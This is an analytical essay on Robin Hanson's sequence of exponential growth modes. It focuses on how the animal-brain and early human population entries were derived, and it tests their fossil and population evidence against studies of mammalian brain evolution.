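# Animal brain growth and early human population as earlier modes in the long-run growth sequence

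## The sequence of growth modes and its pre-human entries

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes the long-run history of the human economy as a sequence of growth modes. A growth mode is a period in which some quantity grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. The quantity is usually world product, the total value of goods and services produced worldwide. Hanson finds three such modes in human history (hunting, farming and industry), each on the order of a hundred times faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to 2000), he inferred from this series that a still faster mode could begin within a century. His favoured candidate is an "AI mode", an economy in which machines do most of the work people now do.

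The three human modes give only two transitions, which is very little to forecast from. Hanson's series also includes an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains over about 550 million years. He began the hunting mode two million years ago with about 10,000 hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage).

Even if the early entries fit the pattern of the later ones, they may not improve the forecast, because a well-measured trend in brain size could have little bearing on what an economy does next. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern. A longer run of modes that did follow one would provide part of such a reason.

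### Doubling times and jumps

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a fixed interval, called its doubling time. The doubling time equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, so a quantity that grows at 0.69% a year doubles in about a century.

Suppose an economy doubles every 100 years for 800 years. After eight doublings, it is 256 times its original size. Then some change lets it double every 10 years. The jump factor, which is the old doubling time divided by the new one, is 10. If the faster mode also lasts for eight doublings, it ends after 80 years. With jump factors of a hundred or more, the faster mode ends far sooner, which is why nearly all the events in a series like Hanson's fall close to the present.

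Hanson's own tables show the jump as a number of "doubles" of the doubling time. This number is the base-2 logarithm of the jump factor, as Hal Finney worked out in a mailing-list reply on 23 March after reading the drafts (Finney 2000). An entry of 7 therefore means that growth became 128 times faster.

### Hanson's model of 2000

There are no records of world product from the Stone Age, so it has to be estimated from population. Through most of history, new productive abilities made people more numerous but hardly richer, because population grew until consumption per head was back near subsistence. The economic historian Brad De Long therefore used estimates of past population to construct a world product series, applying a linear relation between population growth and product per head that seems to hold at low incomes. Hanson converted De Long's series into the number of people who could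 live at subsistence on that much output, and replaced the figures for the time before 10,000 B.C. with two newer population estimates. Those two are the only ones of the resulting 54 data points that fall before 10,000 B.C., although the hunting mode lasts for two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Hanson was the first to study economic output, and not just population, over such a span.

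He tried two ways of joining the modes. The first simply adds up exponential terms. It needs four of them, and one, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning: it seems to be there only to smooth the passage into industry. The second way, which Hanson prefers, uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, a formula that economists use to combine inputs that can partly replace each other:

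C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y that of the new one, and the power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. At a = 1 the two contributions add. A high value gives a sudden switch to whichever is larger, and a value near zero gives a long transition in which the growth rate rises slowly. With three terms, this model has as many free parameters as the four-term sum and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 1.8%.

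The fitted powers are 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the transition from farming to industry. In the formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. With Hanson's numbers, the weight of farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or about one hundredth of a hunting doubling time. The weight of industry takes about 430 years to rise by the same amount, which is nearly half a farming doubling time. According to Hanson, the transitions differed because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

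The table gives the preferred model, with the jumps written as plain factors.

| Mode | What grows | Doubling time | Start or takeover | Jump factor | Doublings | Part of the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Largest brain size | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | unknown | about 16 | No |
| Hunting | World product, inferred from population | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | about 150 | 8.9 | Yes |
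| Farming | World product, mostly inferred from population | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | about 250 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Industry | World product | 6.3 years (about 15 observed) | A.D. 2020 | about 145 (about 60 with the observed figure) | more than 9.2 | Yes |

Hanson derived the top row's doubling time of 34 million years by combining two fossil trends published by the palaeontologist Dale Russell, one in body mass and one in relative brain size. He placed it above the fitted series as what he calls a "reference mode". None of the 54 data points is a brain measurement, so removing the row would leave every other doubling time and the 1.7% error unchanged. The model's good fit is therefore not evidence for the brain entry. Including the row adds a third jump, from brains to hunters, and its size is between those of the other two.

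That extra jump also compares two different kinds of growth. Hanson concedes that brain growth "isn't directly comparable" with the rest, since it is not obviously growth in world product. He includes it because it seems to him the relevant mode before human population began to spread, as an economy of human-like creatures had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. This claim about what made the next mode possible could be right even if brains had grown irregularly, and a smooth trend in brain growth would not prove it.

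The hominin population, by contrast, is included in the fit. The first data point is a population of 10,000 in 2 million B.C., and it directly helps determine the hunting doubling time of 224,000 years. An error in that doubling time would change the two neighbouring jumps in opposite directions. If the true doubling time were half as long, the jump from brains to hunters would be a factor of about 300, and the jump from hunters to farmers a factor of about 125.

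Nobody has observed an economy that doubles every 6.3 years, the figure in the bottom row. It is the model's prediction for growth once the slow transition to industry is complete, and industry's contribution overtakes the older one only in 2020. Finney doubted that such a pace was sustainable. Hanson (2000) replied the same day that growth in the middle of a transition runs at only half its final rate, so the model predicts the observed doubling time of 15 years. The formula gives about 16 years for 1975 and 14 for 2000. It also predicts a doubling time of between 12 and 13 years by 2020, but world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). The comparison is rough, because De Long's preferred series contains an extra factor of four for improvements in product quality since 1800,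 which makes modern growth look faster. Still, the jump of 145 depends on an acceleration that has not yet appeared, and the observed jump is nearer 60.

Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data up to 1900 only. The final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the takeover date moved later, to about 2060. The refitted model predicted 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, compared with actual growth of 37-fold. He concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

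Hanson suggests that the faster modes did not start earlier because a new mode becomes possible only when the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. He later called this minimum the "enabling scale". Roodman observes that the version of the model that adds exponentials, taken literally, has farming and industry already growing among ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. That is impossible, because a farming sector that doubles every 909 years and matches the hunting sector in size in 4856 B.C. would have consisted of less than one person at any time before about 25,000 B.C. The enabling scale also links the brain row to the others, since brain size plays the role there that the size of the economy plays further down the table.

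Roodman models growth as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level reached. Doubling times therefore shrink continuously, and the series has no separate modes. In Hanson's comparison, the best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's version is much more flexible because it allows for random shocks.

### How the early entries came into the series

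The growth sequence did not include animals at first. Hanson (1998) announced the idea in June of that year in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he discussed only world economic growth and expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. In September, in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) called this kind of trendline the strongest case he had heard for a coming "singularity" (loosely, an abrupt break with all earlier trends). He added that it left a lot of uncertainty and that a theoretical model of the change would make him more confident.

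The decisive revision came in the spring of 2000. On 22 March Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, circulated an abstract that listed "at least three" modes and did not include brain growth. The tables of that draft survive because Finney copied them into his reply, and their early part is quite different from the later version. The data started around one million B.C., and the preferred fit opened with two slow terms instead of one. The first had a doubling time of 1,367,000 years, and the second, from 691,000 B.C. onward, had a doubling time of 130,000 years. Growth in the second term was only about 10 times faster than in the first, so the oldest human data, as they stood in March, did not follow the hundredfold pattern.

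The irregularity was gone three weeks later, in the abstract Hanson sent to the list on 12 April (Hanson 2000). That abstract describes a series with a single hunting mode and newer estimates of prehistoric population, which now reach back to two million B.C. Hanson also includes animals for the first time, stating that if brain growth counts as an earlier mode, every mode grew over a hundred times faster than its predecessor. By the May version, the doubling time for hunting had risen from 130,000 to 224,000 years, and the speedup from hunting to farming had risen from a factor of about 140 to about 250.

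Hanson had a good reason for the change. De Long's oldest figures went back to a single 1960 article, and a new genetic study by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues gave better ones. But the early end of the series rests on little data. Replacing three old data points with two new ones was enough to remove one mode and nearly double the length of another. The regular series of jumps from brains to industry dates from the same three weeks.

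The final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* again gave the brain row less weight. Its abstract relies only on the three human modes and says that they "weakly" suggest a new mode with a doubling time of days. Readers had meanwhile treated the row as a full member of the series. In a summary for the same mailing list, Finney (2001) listed 34 million years as the doubling time of an early period dominated by biological evolution, among figures he had introduced as doubling times of economic output.

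Hanson took the sequence furthest back in a 2004 essay for general readers, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reproduced in full in *Robin Hanson*. The essay starts with the universe, where the distance between galaxies should double every ten billion years. The largest brains doubled about 300 times faster. The three human modes then each grew faster than the mode before, by factors of about 150, 250, and either 60 or 150, depending on the doubling time used for industry. Hanson calls these changes remarkably consistent, at 150 to 300 times each, but the last one falls in that range only if industry has a six-year doubling time, which has not been observed.

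The cosmic entry is the weakest in the list. According to the essay, the universe's expansion is only now becoming exponential, so the ten-billion-year figure describes its future more than a period that ended when animals appeared. The universe has also barely completed one doubling, compared with sixteen for brains and seven to ten for each human mode. The list has no entry for the roughly three and a half billion years of life before the first animals, because Hanson knew of no growth rate for them. The boundary between brains and hunters is also blurred, because in the essay hominin brains triple after the hunting mode has begun.

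Hanson was more guarded four years later in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He counts "perhaps five eras" and says that identifying the first two, the universe and brains, and judging their relevance is "very speculative". He uses only the last two transitions, to farming and to industry, to estimate how fast a new mode would grow. When he considers when the industrial era might end, he includes brains, whose sixteen doublings would allow that era to run for several more decades.

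His blog posts are less consistent on this point. In June 2008, on Overcoming Bias, he named four innovations that had overwhelmingly changed the pace of growth. He listed the one that allowed animal brains alongside farming and industry, qualified only by a "perhaps". *The Growth Groove Game*, another post there, describes the biggest brains as growing "roughly exponentially", but gives no doubling time and counts three key changes. *Testing My Growth Model* gives the sequence as primates, foragers, farmers and industry, and describes the data on the animal and forager eras as "pretty poor".

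In that last post, Hanson also revises the model. He now expects the transition from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the one to industry, with growth picking up from around 100,000 years ago. In the 2000 fit, the transition to farming was the sharper of the two and took no more than a few millennia. If its power were 0.094, as for industry, instead of 2.4, the formula would spread the change over some 60,000 years, and much of what the table counts as steady hunting growth would belong to the transition.

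## How animal brains were given a doubling time of 34 million years

Hanson's figure of 34 million years is based on two fossil trends from Russell's 1983 paper *Exponential Evolution*. The body mass of the largest animal alive at a given time doubled roughly every 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became abundant in the fossil record, about 550 million years ago. Brain size relative to body size doubled roughly every 50 million years. Neither trend is a record of the largest brains.

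### From two trends to one number

A large animal needs more brain than a small one just to run its body, so palaeontologists allow for body size when they compare brains. Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the braincases of living and fossil animals, introduced the usual yardstick, the encephalization quotient (EQ). It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass of an average living mammal of the same weight:

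EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

Here E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams. An animal's surface area also scales with the 2/3 power of its volume. Under this power, an animal eight times as heavy should have a brain four times as heavy. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. For a 65-kilogram person, the formula predicts a brain of 194 grams. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the human EQ is about 7. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, puts it at about 8 and allows a power of either 2/3 or 3/4.

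Turned round, the formula makes brain mass proportional to relative brain size times body mass to the power 2/3. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. In doublings per million years, the two trends therefore give

1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) = 0.0200 + 0.0095 = 0.0295

One doubling then takes 1/0.0295 ≈ 34 million years, so 16 doublings fit into 550 million years. Relative brain size accounts for 11 of these and body size for only 5, so the result depends mostly on the 50-million-year trend in relative brain size.

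The arithmetic is right if both trends describe the same animals and each was roughly exponential. Russell's data give reason to doubt both conditions.

### Russell's series of brains

Russell had studied relative brain size in an earlier chapter for a NASA volume on life in the universe. He wanted to know how often human-level intelligence should arise on other planets, so he looked for the highest level of encephalization that any animal had reached at each time. His table has 15 entries, from worms 700 million years ago to *Homo sapiens*. He used the power 2/3, as Jerison did, but set the level of worms and insects at 1. On this scale, living mammals score about 40 and humans 354. Russell also assumed that an animal with twice the encephalization was twice as intelligent, citing work on learning ability in mammals.

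The entries differ greatly in quality. For the first, Russell took brain and body weights of living insects, worms and molluscs, rather than fossils, from a 1940 compilation and assigned their level to the time when he thought such creatures first appeared. For the second, he assigned Jerison's level for lower vertebrates to the earliest jawed fishes, 400 million years ago. The next two are a mammal-like reptile (225 million years ago) and an early mammal (150 million). The other eleven entries all date from the last 75 million years. The first 475 million of the 550 million years that Hanson's trend covers therefore have three data points.

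The hominin values also depend on one another. Russell set *Australopithecus* at 3.39 times the level of *Rooneya*, a fossil primate that had reached the level of living mammals 35 million years ago. He set *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* at 1.3, 1.8 and 2.6 times the level of *Australopithecus*. An error in the value for *Rooneya* would carry through to all four hominin values.

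Russell left out octopuses and squid because he could find almost no published brain and body weights for them. He thought this mattered little, since vertebrates had been the most encephalized animals since they appeared about 500 million years ago.

Russell found that the rate of increase slowed about 230 million years ago, close to the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. He extrapolated that animals would have reached the human level 60 million years ago at the older rate. At the younger rate, going from worms to humans would have taken 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. He speculated that the rate slowed because new ecosystems on land held back nutrients that once flowed into the sea.

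The 20 billion years make sense only if the time axis of Russell's graph was logarithmic as well as the brain axis, and Russell mentions "logarithmic coordinates". A straight line on such a graph is a power law in the number of years before the present. With an ordinary time axis, the two figures would describe a fast exponential followed by a very slow one. The slow one, taking 20 billion years to grow 354-fold, would double every 2.4 billion years and would have grown by only 7% since the break. But in Russell's table the level rose almost ninefold in the last 35 million years alone.

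Russell's figures roughly fit this reading. A line through level 1 at 20 billion years ago and level 354 at 250,000 years ago, his date for *Homo sapiens*, has a slope of −0.52 and comes within a factor of two of his values for *Rooneya* and the earlier hominins. A line through level 1 at 700 million years ago and level 354 at 60 million has a slope of −2.4. The two lines cross at about 275 million years ago, reasonably near the break he reported. Russell also projected the curve 900,000 years into the future by adding 900,000 years to the age of every fossil, a step that would leave the line unchanged on an ordinary time axis.

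On the younger of these curves, the level doubles whenever the time left before the present shrinks by a factor of 3.8. Starting from 200 million years ago, the first doubling takes 147 million years, the second 39 million and the third 10 million. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind Roodman proposes for the human economy, and it has no fixed doubling time. The curve reaches infinity today only because Russell counted time back from today, so it should not be taken literally.

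The acceleration appears whichever curve is chosen. Between the worms and *Rooneya*, the record level doubled about once every 125 million years. From *Rooneya* to modern humans, it doubled about once every 11 million years, and even faster within the human lineage. By Russell's account, the average mammal's level doubled only once in the last 45 million years. A single exponential can run through the first and last points of the record, but its doubling time would average two very different rates.

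### The trend becomes an exponential

By Hanson's account, the 1983 paper made three changes from the chapter. In the paper, relative brain size grows roughly exponentially, whereas the chapter had a break in the trend. The trend starts at the Cambrian explosion instead of 700 million years ago. The paper also adds a second series, the mass of the largest animal, which Hanson needed to convert relative brain size to actual brain size.

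The amount of growth also differs. At one doubling every 50 million years, relative brain size rises about 2,000-fold in 550 million years. The earlier table shows a 354-fold rise in 700 million years, an average of one doubling every 83 million years. Using 83 instead of 50 in Hanson's calculation gives a doubling time of 46 million years for the largest brain, and 12 doublings instead of 16.

The smooth version of Russell's result was circulating before 1983. In *Space Travel and Life Beyond the Earth*, written for a magazine about the search for extraterrestrial life, the radio astronomer Frank Drake (1981) said Russell had found that encephalization rose at a "remarkably uniform, steady rate" for at least half a billion years. Drake did not mention a break, and he contrasted the steady rise of intelligence with changes in anatomy, which he described as having no consistent direction.

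Hanson had at first made a narrower claim. In a mailing-list message of July 1997, he cited Russell and Jerison for a "somewhat steady" increase in the relative brain size of mammals and birds since the mass extinction 65 million years ago. That is about an eighth of the period covered by the later growth series, and the claim concerns two groups of animals rather than the maximum across all animals. Hanson had already discussed maximums in January of that year, when he argued that maximum brain size and maximum body size were both increasing, and said he saw no more evidence of a "local tendency" towards growth in brains than in bodies.

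Hanson has continued to use maximum brain size since then. According to the Overcoming Bias post *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, the biggest brains "have consistently gotten bigger" over the last half billion years. The post also quotes a study of 511 mammal species that found no universal trend. Both can be true because the maximum can keep rising even if only one lineage at a time is raising it. (Lineweaver objects to using EQ, the encephalization quotient, arguing that people chose it because humans have the highest.) But a claim about the biggest brains has to be tested on those brains, and Hanson's calculation doesn't include any of them.

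### An animal that never lived

The largest animal and the most encephalized animal are usually different species. In Russell's table, the most encephalized animal of 75 million years ago is *Stenonychosaurus*, a small dinosaur that lived at the same time as sauropods weighing many tonnes. Today, whales are the largest animals and humans are the most encephalized. Multiplying the record relative brain size by the record body mass to the power 2/3 gives the brain size of a hypothetical animal that holds both records.

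Today this animal would be a 100-tonne whale with a human EQ. By Jerison's formula, an average mammal of that weight would have a brain of 26 kilograms. Multiplying by the human EQ of 7 gives 181 kilograms, and Lineweaver's figure of 8 gives 207. The largest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh about 8 kilograms, so the composite brain is more than 20 times as heavy as any real one, an excess of four and a half doublings.

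Some of the excess arises because very large animals fall below Jerison's line. A 40-tonne sperm whale has an EQ of about 0.6, less than a tenth of the human value. According to a news report carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers at Reading and Durham universities studied around 1,500 species and found that the largest animals do not have proportionally bigger brains and that humans are the exception. Giving the biggest body the highest EQ is therefore a particularly bad guess.

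A further problem is that the composite's brain weight depends on the choice of power. A human brain scaled up to a 100-tonne body weighs 180 kilograms with the power 2/3 and about 330 with 3/4, and nobody can check which is right because there is no such brain to weigh. For a real animal, replacing 2/3 with 3/4 attributes more of the brain to body size and less to encephalization, but doesn't change the brain's weight.

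Body size and relative brain size grew at different times. Bertrand et al. report in *Science* that placental mammals (the group that includes whales and humans) first grew larger bodies after the dinosaurs died out, and their brains became smaller relative to those bodies. Later, in the Eocene, several lineages independently evolved large brains for their body size. Bertrand et al. attribute the early growth to empty niches and the later growth to competition. These differences in timing do not invalidate an average over 550 million years, but they are evidence against two steady trends moving side by side.

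The composite looks no better at the Cambrian end. Running the two trends backwards for 550 million years from the 100-tonne whale shrinks body mass by a factor of about 230 and relative brain size by a factor of about 2,000. The result is a Cambrian animal weighing 430 kilograms, with a relative brain size about a sixth of the value for worms in Russell's earlier table. *Anomalocaris*, one of the largest known Cambrian predators, was about a metre long at most and must have weighed far less.

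The 70-million-year trend is therefore too slow to connect the actual sizes of Cambrian animals and whales. Much of the growth it doesn't account for seems to have come early. TerraDaily's *When Life On Earth Became So Big* reports that the largest organisms went from single-celled forms the size of a dime to cephalopods tens of feet long in about a hundred million years, and that they reached that length in the Ordovician, the period after the Cambrian. At one doubling every 70 million years, body mass would have less than tripled in that time.

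### Doubling times from real brains

The obvious alternative to using the two trends is to compare the largest brain of the Cambrian with the largest brain now. The largest modern brain weighs about 8 kilograms, but any figure for the Cambrian is close to guesswork. Brains rarely fossilize, invertebrates have no braincase to measure, and how much of a simple nervous system counts as brain is partly a matter of definition.

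Some bounds come from applying Russell's level for worms, a fortieth of the level of living mammals, to animals of different sizes. The table does this for four starting values. Its last column uses a human brain of 1.35 kilograms instead of a sperm whale's, because Hanson's argument for including brains concerns a land animal with hands.

| Largest Cambrian brain | Body mass at worm level | Doublings to 8 kg | Doubling time | Doubling time to a human brain |
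|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 g | 6 kg | 13.0 | 42 million years | 53 million years |
| 0.1 g | 190 g | 16.3 | 34 million years | 40 million years |
| 0.01 g | 6 g | 19.6 | 28 million years | 32 million years |
| 0.001 g | 0.2 g | 22.9 | 24 million years | 27 million years |

The lowest row is included mainly to show how little the doubling time depends on the starting brain mass, since the largest animal in the sea surely weighed more than a fifth of a gram. A thousandfold uncertainty in starting brain mass changes the doubling time by a factor of less than two. Hanson's figure of 34 million years is well within the range and exactly matches a starting brain of a tenth of a gram.

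The estimate of 34 million years holds up, but only because two errors in Hanson's calculation roughly cancel. It overstates the growth in relative brain size, because it assigns human encephalization to the largest animals, and it understates the growth in body mass since the Cambrian.

In Hanson's sum, relative brain size supplies eleven of the sixteen doublings and body size five. Between a 190-gram Cambrian animal and a 40-tonne sperm whale, body size supplies almost twelve doublings and relative brain size only four and a half, so most of the growth in the largest real brain comes from larger bodies. This is a problem if the brain row is meant to track something like the capacity for intelligence, because a sperm whale's brain weighs six times as much as a human's, yet sperm whales have not developed an economy. The human column is closer to what Hanson needs, but it no longer tracks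 the largest brain of its time.

The choice of starting brain, and of a whale or a human as the endpoint, has a modest effect on the growth sequence. The jump from brains to hunting could be a factor of anywhere from about 110 to 240, compared with Hanson's figure of about 150.

Two endpoints cannot establish that growth between them was exponential. The average is the same whether brains grew steadily or in a few bursts, and Russell's relative values, the early jump in body size and the mammals of the Eocene all suggest that growth was uneven. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025) provides better measurements for part of this period, with 172 digitized endocasts (casts of the inside of the braincase) of extinct and living animals and EQs calculated from them. These span 60 million years, enough for fewer than two of the sixteen doublings at 34 million years each.

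## Whether animal evolution shows a trend toward larger brains

*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) describes the size of the typical animal as largely unchanged over half a billion years. Hanson attributes the repeated doubling of the largest body and the largest brain to increasing variation among animals. The brain row therefore tracks an extreme, and he does not claim that animals in general have grown larger brains. Such an extreme can rise because natural selection favours larger brains in most lineages, or because lineages diverge by chance, with no preference for large brains.

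### How chance can raise the maximum

Suppose sixteen lineages start with brains of equal size, and every few million years each lineage's brain size doubles or halves with equal probability. After four rounds, we should expect six lineages to be back at their original brain size, one to have a brain sixteen times as large, and one to have a brain a sixteenth as large. The largest brain size would have doubled four times while the median stayed the same.

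Brain size cannot fall below zero, but it has no obvious upper limit. Lineages near zero have little room to evolve smaller brains but can evolve larger ones, so the average eventually rises even if changes in size are random. Biologists call this diffusion, or passive spread. A rising average is therefore weak evidence of a push toward larger brains. Lineages well above the lower limit provide better evidence, because their brains should shrink about as often as they grow if chance alone is at work.

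Diffusion also predicts how fast the record should rise. Let s be the typical change in a lineage's brain size over a million years, measured in doublings, and let N be the number of lineages. After t million years, the largest brain should be roughly this many doublings above the starting point:

s × √(2 × t × ln N)

With a fixed number of lineages, the record rises with the square root of time. If it doubled sixteen times in 550 million years, the first eight doublings would have taken about 140 million years and the last eight about 410 million. Doubling times would therefore lengthen, whereas Russell's values for relative brain size rise faster toward the present.

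If the number of lineages, N, instead grows exponentially at a rate r, then ln N equals r × t and the formula becomes s × t × √(2r). Chance alone can therefore make the record brain size grow exponentially, with a doubling time that depends only on how variable brains are and how quickly lineages multiply.

*Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) proposes this combination of diffusion and a growing number of species as an explanation for the rise of animal intelligence. *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame* (Bogonovich, 2011) had already tested diffusion alone quantitatively. According to Mussini, such models suggest that diffusion cannot account for the exponential rise Russell described without some compounding factor, which the growing number of species could provide. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the number of species did grow exponentially. Some think that diversity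 levelled off and that the apparent growth comes from uneven sampling of the fossil record. Mussini relies on simulations published in 2022, in which regional diversity mostly grew exponentially, interrupted by mass extinctions.

Mussini also reproduces the line that Russell fitted to relative brain size in 1983. The line doubles every 51 million years, which confirms the 50 million that Hanson used. The fit is loose at both ends. The line gives a present-day maximum EQ of about 2.6, little more than a third of the human value, and for the Palaeozoic it uses living animals (a lancelet, a lamprey and a coelacanth) in place of extinct ones.

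### Lineweaver's selection argument

Lineweaver argued against Drake and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who both saw a general trend toward intelligence in the fossil record and found it encouraging for the search for extraterrestrials. He calls their view the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", after the film in which other apes take over the role humans have vacated. The main support for the hypothesis is a chart, based on Jerison's measurements, of relative brain size in vertebrate groups over the past 200 million years, in which the line leading to humans climbs steeply.

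According to Lineweaver, the upward trend in brain size is an effect of choosing to look at brains. He drew a similar chart of nose length relative to body length, which climbs toward the elephant, but people don't conclude from it that evolution favours long noses. If we pick a trait because some living species has it to an extreme degree, that species' ancestors will almost certainly have had less of it, and its history will look like a trend. If we applied the same method to human olfactory lobes, which are extremely small, we would conclude that olfactory lobes generally shrink as animals evolve.

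The brain chart also shows rising lines for dolphins, for birds, and for hoofed mammals and carnivores together. When Lineweaver removed these three lines, every remaining group stayed roughly flat after splitting from the human lineage. He also objects that some lines represent a single species and others represent thousands. He expects that if each species had its own line, some would rise, some would fall, and the vast majority would stay level.

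This is a good argument against treating the human lineage as typical, but a weaker one against Hanson. Picking an extreme trait makes it nearly certain that the trait rose, but does not determine how fast it rose or whether the rise was exponential. A constant doubling time would therefore still be informative if the fossils showed one. Humans also do not have the maximum brain mass among animals. The argument applies more to Hanson's calculation than to his definition, because eleven of the calculation's sixteen doublings come from relative brain size, in which humans do rank first.

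Fossil evidence also counts against the flat lines. Lineweaver treats monkeys as a group whose relative brain size stayed level, but Mussini's review of fossil braincases indicates that Old World and New World monkeys separately went from an EQ of about 1 to more than 3, on a version of the measure that corrects for relatedness. Relative brain size also grew in elephants. *Moeritherium*, an early relative from about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.2, roughly a tenth that of living elephants.

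Lineweaver does not regard such parallel increases as independent. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2, already had a head, a small brain and genes for building and adjusting brains that had evolved over some 500 million years. He compares these genes to a limited set of switches that both lineages inherited, and argues that some of the ancestor's thousands of descendants were bound to flip the same ones. Two increases from the same genetic starting point are therefore weak evidence of how life on another planet would evolve.

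Shared ancestry matters if the growth series is meant to express a general law of growth. It matters less if the series is only about the Earth, since brains grew here whatever the reason. Mussini also offers octopuses and their relatives as a counterexample, because the ancestor they share with vertebrates probably had no brain. Lineweaver had pointed out that octopuses evolved separately for 600 million years without building a radio telescope, but their complex brains are far younger than their split from vertebrates. *Nautilus* has only a simple ring of nerve tissue around its gullet, and the ancestral cephalopods were probably similar.

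### Which mammals grew larger brains

The evidence for a real trend is strongest in mammals, which have left many measurable braincases. Martin and Isler (2010), in *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, reviewed the fossils and concluded that average relative brain size increased in every mammal group with an adequate record. The palaeontologist Othniel Marsh had noticed the pattern by 1874. *Uintatherium*, an early hoofed mammal, had a brain about an eighth the size of a similarly built modern rhinoceros's. Early monkeys and apes from the Oligocene, more than 23 million years ago, had relative brain sizes within the range of living lemurs and below that of any living monkey. In the branch of the carnivores that includes dogs and bears, brains grew in parallel in all the main groups except possibly skunks.

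Martin and Isler accept that the spread of brain sizes widened as the average rose, and that some insectivores have brains hardly larger for their size than those of the earliest placental mammals. But they consider shrinkage rare, whereas pure diffusion should have made it common. They suggest that longer pregnancies and better placentas let many lineages evolve larger brains, because a mother supplies most of the energy for building her offspring's brain.

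Martin and Isler's view of shrinkage conflicted with a 2005 study of bats, which had inferred from living species that brains became smaller in many lineages. They found the study's statistical test invalid because its family tree had branches of equal length, so the test in effect compared groups with many species to groups with few. They also warn about reconstructing the past from living animals. Living members of the dog and bear branch suggest an ancestor of 10 to 50 kilograms, but adding 367 fossil forms lowers the estimate to between 1 and 5 kilograms.

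In *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, the study to which Hanson responded, Shultz and Dunbar (2010) tested directly for a trend across 511 living and fossil species. They modelled brain size as a function of body size and the date when each species' genus first appeared, so the effect of the date measures growth in relative brain size. Relative brain size clearly increased when all the species were pooled, and it increased in four of the six groups analysed separately. The insectivores, one of the two groups without a trend, had only four fossil species in the sample. The slope for primates was five times that for carnivores, and within carnivores the dog branch had a significant trend but the cat branch did not. The groups with the steepest slopes also had the most species living in stable social groups, although a correlation across six groups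 is weak evidence for a cause.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), the Reading and Durham researchers who found that the largest animals lack proportionally large brains, correct for body size differently from Jerison. His EQ assumes a straight line on logarithmic axes, whereas they fitted a curve to 1,504 pairs of brain and body masses in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*. Brain mass changes about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest, so a straight line makes large animals' brains seem too small for their bodies. A single curve for all mammals also fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order.

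Venditti and colleagues then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along every branch of the mammal family tree. On the branch leading to humans, it changed 23 times faster than the background rate for mammals. To test for a trend, they added up the change along the path from the root of the tree to each species and checked whether the species with the most change had the largest relative brains. If the changes had no preferred direction, there would be no such link, because fast change would lead to small brains as often as to large ones. They found a link across all mammals, but it came entirely from primates, carnivores and rodents. In primates, brain mass increased on over 80% of branches and body mass on fewer than 65%.

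The table sets out the findings of the three works by group.

| Group | Martin and Isler (fossil review) | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primates | Increase | Increase, the steepest | Increase, the strongest |
| Carnivores | Increase | Slight increase | Increase |
| Whales and dolphins | Increase in toothed whales | Increase | No trend |
| Horses and rhinoceroses | Increase in horses | Increase | No trend |
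| Rodents | Not discussed | Not in the sample | Increase |
| Insectivores | Little change in some | No trend | No trend |
| Bats | Too few fossils to tell | Not in the sample | No trend |

All three studies agree on primates and carnivores but disagree on whales. Their different measures of relative brain size may partly explain this, since replacing the straight line with a curve matters most for very large animals. Fossils show that early whales had much smaller brains relative to body size than living dolphins, so "no trend" for the whole group must mean that the increases were not general within it.

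EQ can rise without the brain getting larger. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,311 living and 107 extinct species and sorted them into 30 groups, each with its own relation between brain and body size. The mammals with the largest brains evolved them in different ways. In the elephant lineage, bodies grew enormously and brains grew even faster. At the origin of toothed whales, brains and bodies probably both shrank, but bodies shrank more, so relative brain size rose. Dolphins later evolved smaller bodies and larger brains. Smaers and colleagues conclude that EQs are comparable only between groups with similar slopes relating brain size to body size, which rules out many of the comparisons in a record that runs from worms to humans.

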